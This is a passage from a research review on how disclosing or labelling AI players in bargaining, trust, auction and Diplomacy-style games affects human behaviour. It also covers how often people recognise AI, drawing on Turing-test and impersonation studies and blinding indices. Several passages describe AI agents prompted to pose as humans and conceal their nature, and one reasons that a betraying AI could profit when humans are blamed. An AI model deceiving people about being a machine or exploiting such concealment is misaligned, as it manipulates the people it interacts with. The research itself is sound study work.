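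They argue that how an opponent is described matters, rather than simply whether it is human or machine. This fits their finding that the imitating AI left prices unchanged while the optimising AI lowered them. But the estimates for "an AI" and "an AI trained to play optimally" are only 5.6 points apart, and each could be off by about six or seven points, so the two labels might have had the same effect. The data best support a difference in bidding between the labels "a human" and "an AI trained to play optimally".

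The other experiments did not test the label "AI" on its own either. Dvorak and colleagues told participants that the AI was ChatGPT, gave them detailed information about it and showed them examples of its output. The word "bot" may have suggested a crude script to participants on Mechanical Turk in 2017.

An experiment in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) included prisoner's dilemmas in a human and an AI condition, with partners whose strategies ranged from always cooperating to never cooperating. In nearly half of all cases, participants expected their partner to cooperate and cooperated themselves, slightly more often in the AI condition. An AI label therefore does not always reduce cooperation, and the lower cooperation in the other two experiments may depend on what people took "bot" or "ChatGPT" to mean.

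The effect of a label on a manipulation score also depends on the AI's goal. Being known as a machine could lower the score of an AI that needs people's cooperation, as in a game of alliances, if people react as they did to S++. It could raise the score in a game of threats such as the auction, where a bidder benefits if the rival backs down and a reputation for optimal play might make that more likely.

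### Stated odds

Neither experiment with uncertain opponents shows how people respond to different odds of facing a human. Dvorak and colleagues did not tell participants in the opaque condition how often partners delegated, so participants had to guess. Ferraz and Houf told participants the true odds, but their equation uses one variable for every description that names a human. It adds the same 6.7 points for someone who is certain of facing a human as for someone with an even chance, so it cannot test whether the odds matter. Their table allows a direct comparison between the 206 human pairs who read "a human" and the 52 who read "human or AI", but these groups took part in different sessions.

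Both experiments also involved odds close to one half. In a Diplomacy game with a single AI, each of a person's six opponents has a one-in-six chance of being the machine. People might ignore a chance that small, or they might spend the game trying to identify the machine. Researchers could test this without lying by randomly assigning each pair a probability that the opponent is a machine, announcing that probability and using it to draw the opponent.

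## Group experiments in which players choose their partners

Someone who distrusts an AI can only cooperate less with it in a two-player game, but can choose another partner when there are three or more players. A Diplomacy player who doubts one neighbour can ally with another, and several players can agree to attack the one they think is a machine. In Avalon, players can leave a suspect off a quest without penalty. The six-player version in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (2023) has parties of two or three, so at least three players are left out of every quest. Players may also keep a known AI in an alliance but offer it worse terms, such as fewer of the captured supply centres.

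Organisers can make it harder for players to single out the AI by not revealing which player it is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a tournament without dialogue that used this arrangement, which the bot Diplodocus won. If the six humans in each game had known which seat the AI held, they could have joined forces against it. Some players in Meta's games without dialogue did try to identify the agent in order to attack it.

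Labels may matter much less in a group whose members can't single anyone out. In the main game of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, three people and a bot contributed to a common pot for ten rounds. Some groups read that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. Players could not choose partners and saw only the group's combined result. The label did not predict how much they cooperated. Anyone who held back money to spite the AI would also have hurt the two other people.

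### Dividing twelve points

Godazgar and colleagues ran a three-player bargaining game in which any two players could share all the points and leave the third with nothing. Their 2,234 participants came from 776 groups, and each group bargained for ten rounds over how to divide 12 points. The screen showed a triangular grid in which each cell stood for one division. Players proposed a division by moving to its cell, and a deal became final when at least two of them had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round and lost value steadily, reaching zero after two minutes. Players could not write to each other.

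Every player was human, but each saw the other two labelled as Human or AI and did not know their own label. Labels and groups stayed the same for all ten rounds. The table covers groups that contained both labels, and the opening offers are from players who faced one opponent with each label.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
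| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a player labelled Human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Opening offer from a player labelled AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

People labeled as AI earned about 18% less than those labeled as human. They also made lower offers to others labeled as AI, as one would expect of people who didn't know their own labels.

The researchers told some groups that they might be playing with AI agents, and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to one. The gap was £0.160 under the first description and £0.148 under the second. A modest difference between the two is possible, but there is little sign that people treated an AI better because a person would receive its winnings. Dvorak and colleagues had likewise found that people were less generous towards ChatGPT even when it decided for a real participant.

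### Exclusion and worse terms

A player's average earnings equal the chance of being in the agreement multiplied by the average earnings when included. The gap between the labels can therefore be split into two parts:

(0.882 − 0.835) × 0.93 + (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.86 = 0.044 + 0.106 = £0.150

The multiplier 0.93 is the average of the two groups' earnings when included, and 0.86 is the average of their inclusion rates. Exclusion accounts for £0.044 of the gap, or 29%, and worse terms account for the other 71%. (The total is slightly below the £0.154 difference in the table because it gives each round equal weight rather than each participant.)

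This split probably understates the importance of a third player. It counts someone who accepts a poor offer to avoid being left out as included on bad terms, even though the threat of exclusion lowered the offer. Nobody can make that threat in a two-player game. The calculation also compares only the rounds in which players were included, and the labels affected which rounds those were, so it describes the gap without establishing its causes.

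In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about £0.117 less than those labelled Human even when all three players joined the agreement. Such agreements made up 58% of those with complete records. In two-player agreements, people kept about 0.18 points more for themselves with an AI partner than with a human one, which is not clearly different from zero.

*An Experiment on Gender Representation in Majoritarian Bargaining* used the same bargaining structure but reported a different pattern. Women earned less than men mainly because others excluded them from alliances, while their shares within alliances contributed much less to the gap. The rules of the game therefore do not determine which form a penalty takes. An organiser who records only whether others include an AI may miss most of the penalty, as would have happened with the labels in the previous experiment, and one who records only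 the AI's share may miss the penalty from exclusion.

### One AI among humans

The gap was largest when only one member of the group had an AI label.

| Labels in the group | Average earnings, Human label | Average earnings, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Three Human | £0.805 | – |
| Two Human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 |
| One Human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 |
| Three AI | – | £0.768 |

The three players' average earnings add up to about £2.42 both in an all-Human group and in a group with one AI label. The label therefore hardly changed the total but moved money from one player to the other two. The lone player with an AI label earned £0.146 less than a member of an all-Human group, while the other two earned £0.077 more each. The gap between this player and the humans in the same game was therefore £0.223, about a third of which is the humans' gain. Tournament organisers who want to measure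 how much a label lowers an AI's score should compare that score with the same AI's score in games without the label. Comparing it with the scores of humans in the same game could overstate the effect, because those humans may have profited from the AI's exclusion.

Two players can exclude a third without planning to. Players labelled Human who faced one opponent of each kind made 62.9% of their two-player agreements with the other Human, while players labelled AI in the same position made only 52.8% of theirs with the Human. Neither group knew its own label, so the difference probably comes from how all three players' preferences combine. In a group of two Humans and one AI, each Human tends to prefer the other, so they easily reach a deal. In a group of one Human and two AIs, both players labelled AI may want to deal with the Human, who can pair with only one of them.

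A labelled AI playing Diplomacy with six humans would resemble the lone player here. If the effect carries over, its score would suffer more than in games like those of Wongkamjan and colleagues, where copies of Cicero held most of the seats. But Diplomacy is very different from bargaining over points. An isolated player in the bargaining game loses its share of one round's money, whereas in Diplomacy it may lose its units, though the other players may also need it to counter a stronger rival.

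### What an all-human design isolates

Because people made every decision and didn't know their own labels, the gap comes entirely from how other players responded to the labels. A real AI might hold out for longer than a person, accept almost anything, or offer more to overcome a bad reputation, and in a game with chat it could argue for better treatment.

At the end of the experiment, 204 of the 2,227 participants who answered (9.2%) said they had doubted that the opponents labeled as AI were really AI. Widespread doubt would have made the experiment less informative. About 540 participants never saw an AI label, so the rate among those who did could have been as high as 12%. Both figures are low compared with Ferraz and Houf's auction, where most participants who were told they faced a human ended up guessing that it was an AI. People may find an AI label easier to believe than a human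 one, at least when they can judge only by moves on a grid.

The penalty did not clearly change over the ten rounds. It shrank by an estimated £0.004 per round, with a 95% interval from a fall of £0.012 to a rise of £0.004. Even the steepest fall in that range would have left a penalty of about £0.10 in the last round. Opening offers did not become more equal overall, and among proposers labelled Human, the difference between their offers to Human and AI opponents grew slightly.

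### Bots that competed with people for partners

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 975 participants played a modified trust game. The experiments used real AI players, which behaved very differently from people. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points, sent the same question to two candidates and read their replies. The selector then either kept the points or gave them all to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30 and the candidate decided how many to return.

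Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave the bots the rules and a short personality description but no strategy. Selectors met a new combination of candidates each round, so they could learn how candidates generally behaved but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

The experiments covered all three main ways of informing players:

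- In Study 1, the researchers told nobody that bots might be playing, and they analysed nine rounds.
- In Study 2, they told all participants that some candidates could be bots. In half the groups, icons also showed which candidates were human and which were bots. Each group played ten rounds.
- Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 18 rounds.

Study 1 did not tell participants about the AI players. Studies 2 and 3 compared groups that were only warned that AI players might be present with groups that also saw them labelled. The researchers assigned participants to these conditions at random, so Studies 2 and 3 directly test what labels add to a warning, which the Diplomacy tournaments could not do.

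### Good behaviour without credit

The bots in Study 1 were more profitable partners than the humans, returning 19.1 of the 30 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates in the same groups. Their replies were also longer, averaging 120 characters compared with 48 for humans, so selectors could in principle have told them apart easily. A selector who always picked the candidate with the longer reply would have chosen the more profitable one in about 76% of rounds. The real selectors did so in only 63%, even in the second half of the game.

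The selectors did not prefer the bots. They chose a human in 45% of rounds and a bot in 41%, and kept their points in the rest. Their expectations explain why:

| Candidate in Study 1's mixed groups | Points selectors expected | Points returned | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.8 | 11.4 | +1.4 |
| Bot | 13.7 | 19.1 | −5.4 |

In mixed groups, selectors expected humans and bots to return almost the same amount. In groups without bots, their expectations were close to what human candidates returned, so they were capable of judging people. In mixed groups, they seem to have credited humans with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for the humans' selfishness. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that this error grew over the rounds. Selectors judged human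 candidates about right in the first round, but by the last they expected 13.7 points from them and would have received 9.7.

A general suspicion that bots were present did not correct this. At the end of Study 1, 83% of participants in mixed groups believed their group had included at least one bot, but so did 55% of those in groups without bots. The warning in Study 2 made no visible difference either. In rounds where selectors invested, they chose a human 53% of the time in the undisclosed groups and 50% in the forewarned ones. This comparison is not randomised, because the groups took part in different studies, but it suggests that people need to know which players are machines before they can favour or avoid them.

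### How labels reversed the preference

In the labelled groups of Study 2, selectors at first avoided the bots and later preferred them.

| Study 2, labelled groups | Chose a human | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Last five rounds | 39% | 54% |

Low expectations do not seem to explain the early avoidance. In those first two rounds, selectors expected slightly more points from bots than from humans, though the difference was not statistically significant. They may have felt uneasy giving money to a machine or preferred to give it to a person. Both gaps in the table are only just significant, because players in a group influence one another, so the 150 participants in this condition count as 15 independent groups. The longer Study 3 had the same reversal, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

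Jiang and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model of learning. After each investment, the selector adjusts their expectation by a fraction α of the surprise:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (points returned − old expectation)

Suppose that a selector expects 12 points from everyone and that α is 0.3 (an invented value). A bot returns 19 points, and in the next round a human returns 10. With labels, the selector's expectation for bots rises to 12 + 0.3 × 7 = 14.1, and the expectation for humans falls to 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 11.4. Without labels, the selector has only one expectation, which rises to 14.1 and then falls to about 12.9, so the selector learns nothing about the difference between bots and humans.

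The researchers' full model allows selectors to make partial mistakes, so that a surprise from one kind of candidate also shifts what they expect from the other. In the labelled groups, disappointment with humans hardly affected what selectors expected from bots. In groups without labels, a model with separate expectations for humans and bots predicted selectors' beliefs no better than a model with a single expectation for both.

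By the final round of Study 2, selectors in labelled groups expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They were still a little too pessimistic about bots, but their expectations were much more accurate. They also made better choices, earning an average of 2.7 points per round less than the best available choice would have given them, compared with 3.9 less in the forewarned groups.

Even without labels, selectors came to choose bots more often than humans. In the forewarned groups of Study 3, which had no labels, selectors chose bots in 50% of the last nine rounds and humans in 41%. But as they turned away from humans, they also began to keep their points more often, whereas selectors in labelled groups moved to the bots. People can eventually learn something from the candidates' messages alone, but with labels they learned faster and knew where to invest instead.

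### Why one penalty lasted and the other did not

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two sets of results is that the labels carried different information. GPT-4o returned far more than people did, so the word "bot" became a useful sign of a good partner. In the bargaining experiment, the players labelled AI were also people and behaved like everyone else, so ten rounds with them gave nobody a reason to prefer partners labelled AI.

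This explains why no preference for AI developed, but not why the penalty failed to shrink. Players who learned that opponents labelled AI bargained like humans should have started to treat them equally. Financial incentives may explain why they did not. Selectors in Study 2 who picked a human over a labelled bot gave up about seven points on average, but players in the bargaining game profited from the prejudice, since those labelled Human earned more alongside one AI than in an all-Human group. Low offers may also have persisted because a player who accepts two points in one round gives the others little reason to offer four in the next.

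In the prisoner's dilemma of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, yet the penalty lasted throughout the game, so lost earnings can't be the whole explanation. Those players had one partner each and could not compare a bot with a human. Selectors could make that comparison in most rounds, and they saw what both candidates had decided to return, including the one they had rejected. Diplomacy players never find out whether a rejected ally would have kept its word, so they would probably learn more slowly.

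No experiment has yet combined these features. A bargaining study that crossed Human and AI labels with fair, generous and selfish play would test whether good behaviour is enough to remove the penalty in a game where players gain by discriminating.

### A single game and a league of many

In a tournament of one game, a labelled AI mostly meets people who have no experience of it. The results of both studies suggest that its score will include a penalty for the label. The many turns of a Diplomacy game give players some time to change their minds, but in the bargaining groups the penalty remained after ten rounds with the same partners. The score would be a fair estimate of how the AI performs on first contact with people who know it is an AI, but a poor estimate of how it performs once they are used to it.

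Exclusion also distorts some manipulation scores more than others. A persuasion rate leaves out conversations that never happened because nobody wanted to talk to the AI. That isolation can lower the AI's win rate, but the win rate alone doesn't show the cause. Organisers could record how often other players approach the AI, how often they include it in an alliance or quest party, and what it receives when they do.

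Warning players that a machine is present without labelling it should cause less exclusion than labelling it, at least at first, because players who want to exclude the machine have to identify it. Over a league, players may learn to spot the machine, as returning players may have done in the games of Wongkamjan and colleagues, and the league would then gradually come to resemble one with labels.

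In a league that labels its AI players, an AI's score depends on what players have already learned. Jiang and colleagues' bots were less popular than humans at first but became more popular within ten rounds, although their behaviour did not change. An average over all ten rounds would have hidden both results. A league should therefore group an AI's scores by how many games its opponents had already played against a labelled AI. It should also avoid comparing an agent that joined in the first week with one that joined in the tenth.

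The direction of the change would depend on how the AI behaves. These bots had no instruction to win, and they kept their promises more reliably than people did. Players would presumably learn to avoid anything labelled as an AI if that AI regularly betrayed its allies. If they couldn't tell which players were machines, they might blame humans for some of its betrayals, just as they credited humans with the bots' generosity. Such an AI could therefore score higher in an undisclosed league than in a labelled league, and the difference could grow with every game.

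A shared "AI" label creates another problem when several agents compete. In the tournament that Diplodocus won, four agents took turns in the single AI seat, playing 50 games each. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the score, while the weakest agent, DORA, averaged 13%. If the organisers had marked that seat "AI", players' experience with one agent would have influenced how they treated the next. A dishonest agent could have exploited the trust that reliable ones had earned. Giving each agent a permanent name would let players judge it by its own record, but they would need more games to learn about each one.

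Players carry what they learn from one game to the next, so a proper test of such effects would have to count each whole league as a single observation. Jiang and colleagues could run 15 groups per condition because their game was short, but 15 full Diplomacy leagues for each form of disclosure would require hundreds of players and thousands of hours of play.

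## How often players recognise the AI

A warning or label has less effect if most players would have recognised the AI anyway. To predict this effect, organisers need an estimate of the recognition rate, r in the mixture formula. Turing tests provide one, but only for judges whose only task is to identify the machine.

### Recent Turing tests

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which Jones and Bergen had instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. A later replication gave participants 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

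Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, objected that Turing had never set a time limit. They ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one judge mistook the machine for the human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no limit in a Finnish-language test in May 2026. They expected their 36 judges to spot the model, because it would have been trained on much less Finnish than English, but the judges did no better than chance.

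| Program | Time limit | Judges who took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with a persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | None | 3% |
| ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish | None | 44% (8% undecided) |

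Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits explain the earlier successes. The Finnish result suggests that more time alone isn't enough for judges to recognise the AI, since those games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. But ChatGPT 5.2 is a much newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, and the Finnish test also removed two clues that can reveal an agent in a game with live chat. Judges sent one question at a time and saw both answers at once, so they couldn't compare reply speed. They also couldn't compare length, because the software prompted the model to write about as many words as the human had.

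The Finnish test was also small, with only 36 judges. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But a rough 95% interval for the accuracy of people like these judges extends above two-thirds.

A model's instructions seem to matter as much as the model itself. GPT-4o without a persona did about as badly as ELIZA, a program some sixty years older. An agent prompted only to win at Diplomacy may therefore be much easier to recognise than the same model told to pass as a person. Writing such instructions takes little skill. The researchers in Finland gave the model the same description of the experiment that participants had read and asked it to write its own prompt.

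Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If it had seemed identical to a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The Finnish judges' explanations show how this can happen. A third of their assessments relied on language, and many of these treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. These assessments were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Anyone who takes slang as proof of a human will misjudge an agent like the one in Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games, which its developers had told to use slang.

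Recognition also depends on who is judging. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but could not discuss fear or the discipline of training convincingly. Experienced Diplomacy players may similarly recognise a machine by how it discusses an alliance, even if its English is perfect.

### Teammates in a ten-minute discussion

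Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, recruited 905 adults online and put them in groups of three, some with one or two AI members. The participants did not know that an AI might be present. The groups had ten minutes to rank items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discuss how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and pedestrians, or invent a film plot.

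Everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The AI agents checked the conversation about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of writing a message each time. The researchers told them to write casually, make occasional small errors and not reveal that they were AI. After the discussion, each participant classified both teammates as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". The table covers the 871 people whose answers the researchers could match to the right teammates.

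| Teammate | Answered "AI" | Answered "Human" | Answered "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (855) | 263 (30.8%) | 448 (52.4%) | 144 (16.8%) |
| Human (887) | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) |

Participants answered "AI" for nearly a third of their AI teammates (top row) and for 27.6% of their human teammates. This difference of about three percentage points is small enough to be due to chance, so the top row alone is not good evidence that participants recognised AI teammates.

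The recognition rate can be estimated from these two figures. Suppose that a share r of participants really recognised the AI and that everyone else answered as people did about a human teammate. Then

0.308 = r + (1 − r) × 0.276

which gives r = 0.044, or about 4%. Sampling error alone would allow anything from zero to about 10%. The assumption is crude, since people who half-noticed something odd might have chosen "Not sure". Still, 4% is a better value for the mixture formula than 31%, because most of the "AI" answers seem to have had little to do with what the teammate was.

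The agents influenced their groups even though few people recognised them. Agents instructed to be contrarian made participants feel less safe about speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion. Supportive agents improved the discussion in groups with two humans. Yan and colleagues report that these effects remained after they adjusted for how well each participant identified teammates. But they measured identification after the discussion, so the adjustment has the same weakness as controlling for a guess made after a game.

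These participants had little reason to examine one another, because nobody was supposed to be lying and nobody gained by finding a machine. Players in Mafia or Diplomacy reread messages to look for deceit, so they might notice more. The low recognition rate is therefore better evidence about ordinary online teamwork than about tournaments.

### Bang's blinding index

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask patients which treatment they think they received. They often summarise the answers with an index named after the statistician Heejung Bang. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, a report of a trial with real and sham laser devices, defines it as the proportion of correct guesses minus the proportion of incorrect ones. Researchers calculate it separately for each arm, meaning each group of patients who received the same treatment.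 In a game study, one arm consists of the guesses about AI opponents and the other of the guesses about human opponents:

blinding index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers

A "not sure" answer adds to the denominator but not to the numerator. For Yan and colleagues' data, the index is

- AI teammates: (263 − 448) ÷ 855 = −0.22
- human teammates: (495 − 245) ÷ 887 = 0.28

A value of 1 means every guess in that arm was correct, and −1 means every guess was wrong. At 0, right and wrong guesses are equal in number, as they would be on average if players tossed a coin, or if they all answered "not sure". *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?* classifies values between −0.2 and 0.2 as random guessing, higher values as "unblinded" and lower values as "opposite guess".

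By this standard, participants were unblinded about their human teammates and guessed the opposite about the AI ones. That sounds as if two different things went wrong, but one habit explains both results, because most participants answered "Human" whoever the teammate was. This answer was correct for humans and incorrect for AI. The two values have to be read together:

| How players guess | Index for AI opponents | Index for human opponents |
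|---|---|---|
| They recognise everyone correctly | 1 | 1 |
| They guess at random | 0 | 0 |
| They call everyone human | −1 | 1 |
| They call everyone an AI | 1 | −1 |
| They mistake each kind for the other | −1 | −1 |

If an organiser asks players only about the AI, an index of 0.8 could mean that they recognised it or that they suspected every opponent of being an AI. Asking the same question about human opponents would separate these explanations. In Ferraz and Houf's auction, for example, players' guesses give an index of 0.81 for the agents but −0.34 for people, so suspicion of everyone accounts for much of the apparent recognition.

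*A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* criticises Bang's index for this reason. In an acupuncture trial it discusses, 33 of 44 patients who had received the real treatment guessed that it was real, as did 36 of 45 who had received a sham. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group, which looks like failed blinding, and −0.60 for the second. But the patients' guesses did not depend on which treatment they had received, so they could not tell the real one from the sham.

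Averaging the two indices removes the effect of a general preference for one answer. Players who call everyone human score −1 and 1, which average to 0, while perfect recognition still gives 1. The average is 0.03 for Yan and colleagues' participants, very close to the 0 expected from guessing, and 0.23 for the auction. Organisers should publish both indices as well as the average, because a general suspicion of machines can change how people play even if it doesn't help them identify one.

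The average also shows that GPT-4.5 was unusual. Judges were right 27% of the time and wrong 73%. Because judges in a three-party test make a single choice, an error about the machine is also an error about the person, so the score is −0.46 in both arms. This matches the last row of the table, where people detect a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. A score well below zero in both arms therefore does not indicate especially good blinding, since players who learned the right answers could reverse their guesses and be right most of the time.

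Yan and colleagues used a different measure, adding the share of AI teammates identified as AI to the share of humans identified as human and subtracting 1. Without their adjustment for small numbers, the totals give 0.308 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.13, which seems worse than guessing because the measure counts "Not sure" as a wrong answer. A participant who answered "Not sure" about everyone would score −1, the same as one who got everyone wrong. Bang's index gives the uncertain participant 0, which better describes someone who can't tell.

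### Pupils who hunted their doubles

Players recognise the AI much more often when they know that machines are present and must find them to win. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) built a game called DoppelBot and tested it with middle-school pupils at a summer camp. Three pupils chatted under code names with three AI players, each impersonating one of the pupils. The AI players used the pupils' names, hobbies and favourite animals, and copied the style of their messages. After each 100-second round, the pupils voted on whom to eliminate, and won if they removed all three machines.

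On the first day, 79.3% of votes went to an AI player. On the second day, 86.7% did, even though the pupils had by then supplied more personal information and the impersonators had become more like them. The statistical evidence for this improvement is weak (p = 0.10).

These percentages overstate the pupils' skill. In the first round, each pupil faced three machines and two humans, so a random vote for another player would have been right 60% of the time. Pupils could also easily recognise the impostor that claimed to be them and vote for it without judging anyone else. Eliminating a player required a majority, which gave pupils a reason to follow one another's votes.

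At first the pupils relied mainly on language. They distrusted perfect grammar and outdated slang, and one pointed out that nobody had said "fam" for about three years. The machines repeated themselves and wrote about 33 characters per message, while pupils averaged fewer than nine. By the second day, pupils had begun to test what the machines could know. One pupil asked what colour the wall was and how many people were in the chat. The AI player answered six to the second question, but every pupil knew that only three were people. Messages that exploited gaps in the machines' knowledge rose from 3% to 15% of the total.

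Questions about the wall work only if the humans are in the same room. Players in an online tournament are in different places, but they may share other knowledge they can ask about, such as an earlier season of their league. They also have more time than the pupils did. Two researchers who read the complete transcripts at leisure identified about 92% of players correctly on both days, so the text contained clues that the pupils missed in the fast-moving chat.

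The AI players ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model. A stronger one might make fewer of these mistakes, and developers can remove an odd phrase by editing the prompt. But the pupils' change of method is likely to matter with any model, because a machine in a text chat has no information about what its opponents can see around them unless someone provides it.

An earlier study shows how quickly such clues can go out of date. For *Helmsman of the Masses?*, Du and Zhang (2024) had eight students each play five games of Werewolf with six copies of GLM-3, a Chinese language model. In interviews afterwards, all eight said the models were easy to recognise because they kept urging other players to share more information and did not analyse the game. The models also made factual mistakes, such as accusing a player of silence before that player's turn.

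The students never had to distinguish the models from people, so this result is not a recognition rate. Each student was the only human in the game, and the researchers had explained the purpose of the experiment beforehand. The students' reason is still useful, because the giveaway was poor play rather than unnatural language. If a model learns to analyse the game, it becomes both harder to beat and harder to recognise. An organiser would then see its manipulation score rise without knowing how much each change contributed.

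### Suspicion in the Personal Imitation Game

People may notice that something is wrong with a message without concluding that a machine wrote it. The Personal Imitation Game in *Who are you?* provides some evidence of this. The researchers built an AI impersonator of one of their team from ten years of his private messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends then chatted with him and the AI at the same time and tried to decide which was really him, believing that the impersonator was a mutual friend.

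Thirteen of the 20 chose the real person, which is not clearly better than chance in such a small group. In a separate round, the AI played against a friend who was also imitating the real person, and the interrogator chose the AI in seven of ten games. Before the debriefing, the researchers asked everyone whether any player might have been an AI, and six of the 20 (30%) said they had suspected it. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

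The friends noticed that the AI used too many emojis, opened several messages with the same greeting and never reacted to an insult that the real person would have answered. But under the rules, they expected one player to be a person doing an imperfect imitation, which may be why most of them didn't report suspecting an AI.

Games of deception may help conceal an AI in the same way. A player who contradicts themselves in Mafia looks like a member of the mafia, and a Diplomacy player who forgets a promise looks like a traitor. An AI that makes these mistakes may lose trust without anyone recognising it as an AI. Its score then drops because it lied badly, which a measurement of manipulation should capture, rather than because players knew it was a machine.

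None of the six suspicious friends mentioned timing. The researchers had added delays, and the AI took about 25 seconds to reply, close to the human median of 26. Human reply times varied much more, but nobody seems to have noticed the difference.

The researchers treat their 30% cautiously. The question itself suggested an AI, and people answered from memory about the whole session rather than a particular opponent. The session included a round with only human players, but the researchers have no separate answers about it, so they can't tell how many people would have reported suspicion with no AI present. Yan and colleagues found almost the same percentage of "AI" answers about machines, but nearly as many about humans. The missing comparison could therefore completely change the meaning of the 30%.

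### Asking during play, afterwards or not at all

Asking players during the game records their beliefs before they know the result. In the Finnish test, judges gave an opinion after every answer as well as at the end:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each answer | 37% | 39% | 24% |
| At the end | 47% | 44% | 8% |

The judges became more willing to decide, but their accuracy did not improve. If tournament organisers had recorded only how confidently players named a machine, they would have wrongly concluded that players were getting better at recognising one.

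Those judges already knew that one respondent was a machine, so repeating the question gave them no new information. In an undisclosed game, the first such question alerts players that an AI may be taking part, so they are no longer blinded when they answer later ones. Even players who were told beforehand may start looking for clues because they are asked repeatedly. This could partly explain the rising F-scores for Cicero in the games of Wongkamjan and colleagues.

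Asking players after the game whether they recognised an AI doesn't affect how they play, but their answers mix what they thought at the time with what they think once the question has been raised. Yan and colleagues gave participants no hint of an AI until a survey offered "AI" as a possible answer for each teammate. Their table includes 245 people mistaken for AI. Participants may have suspected some of them during the chat, and others only after reading the question and searching their memories for something odd.

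A more careful survey would start with an open question, such as whether anything about the other players had seemed unusual. Participants who mention an AI in response probably thought of it themselves. The survey could then ask directly about each opponent. The open answers would tend to understate how much players suspected an AI during the game, and the direct answers would tend to overstate it, so together they would give a range. Both kinds of question have to come before the debriefing.

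The answer options also affect the results. The laser trial forced patients to choose between "active" and "sham" and asked for their reasons. A forced choice makes people with no idea appear to have an opinion, while a "not sure" option lets cautious people hide a real suspicion. Segersven and Henttonen asked for a choice and a confidence rating, and counted the least confident choices as undecided, which preserves both the guess and the uncertainty.

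Organisers who don't ask players whether they suspect an AI avoid planting suspicion, but they learn only what players say spontaneously. Cicero's 82 opponents made only one such remark. A study can record spontaneous remarks and also survey players after the game, since neither method interferes with the other.

In a league, players who answer a question about AI after one game will remember it in the next, so they are effectively forewarned in their later games. Organisers could ask each player only after that player's last game, or ask a random few after each round and use those players' later games only as evidence about forewarned play.

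### People mistaken for machines

If players trust opponents less when they suspect them of being machines, humans who are wrongly suspected also score lower, which lowers the human scores that researchers compare with an AI's. Yan and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the size of this error.

Suppose that anyone, human or AI, persuades 30% of players who take them for a person and 15% of those who take them for a machine. These are the invented rates of agents X and Y. If players suspect humans as often as in Yan and colleagues' study, and treat those they are unsure about as people, the scores are

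- human: 0.276 × 15 + 0.724 × 30 = 25.9%
- AI: 0.308 × 15 + 0.692 × 30 = 25.4%

The AI seems almost as persuasive as a person, and in this example it is exactly as persuasive to players who hold the same belief about their opponent. But the human score is about four points lower than it would be if nobody suspected people of being machines. An organiser who compared the AI with people in an older study, done when hardly anyone expected a machine, would find a 4.6-point gap and might blame the AI's arguments.

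The error can also make the AI look better than it is. Suppose a warning raises suspicion of humans from 10% to 50% and leaves suspicion of an easily recognised AI at 90%. The human score falls from 28.5% to 22.5%, while the AI stays at 16.5%. The gap halves, although the AI is no more persuasive.

Humans suspected of being the AI can also be voted against. About a fifth of the pupils' votes in DoppelBot on the first day went to other pupils. One pupil admitted to voting against two humans in the first game, one of them for "talking like an AI". Pupils who spelled and punctuated correctly were particularly at risk of being voted against. Another pupil said it had been fun to pretend to be an AI, which makes the human answers harder to interpret because players had good reason to suspect that pupil.

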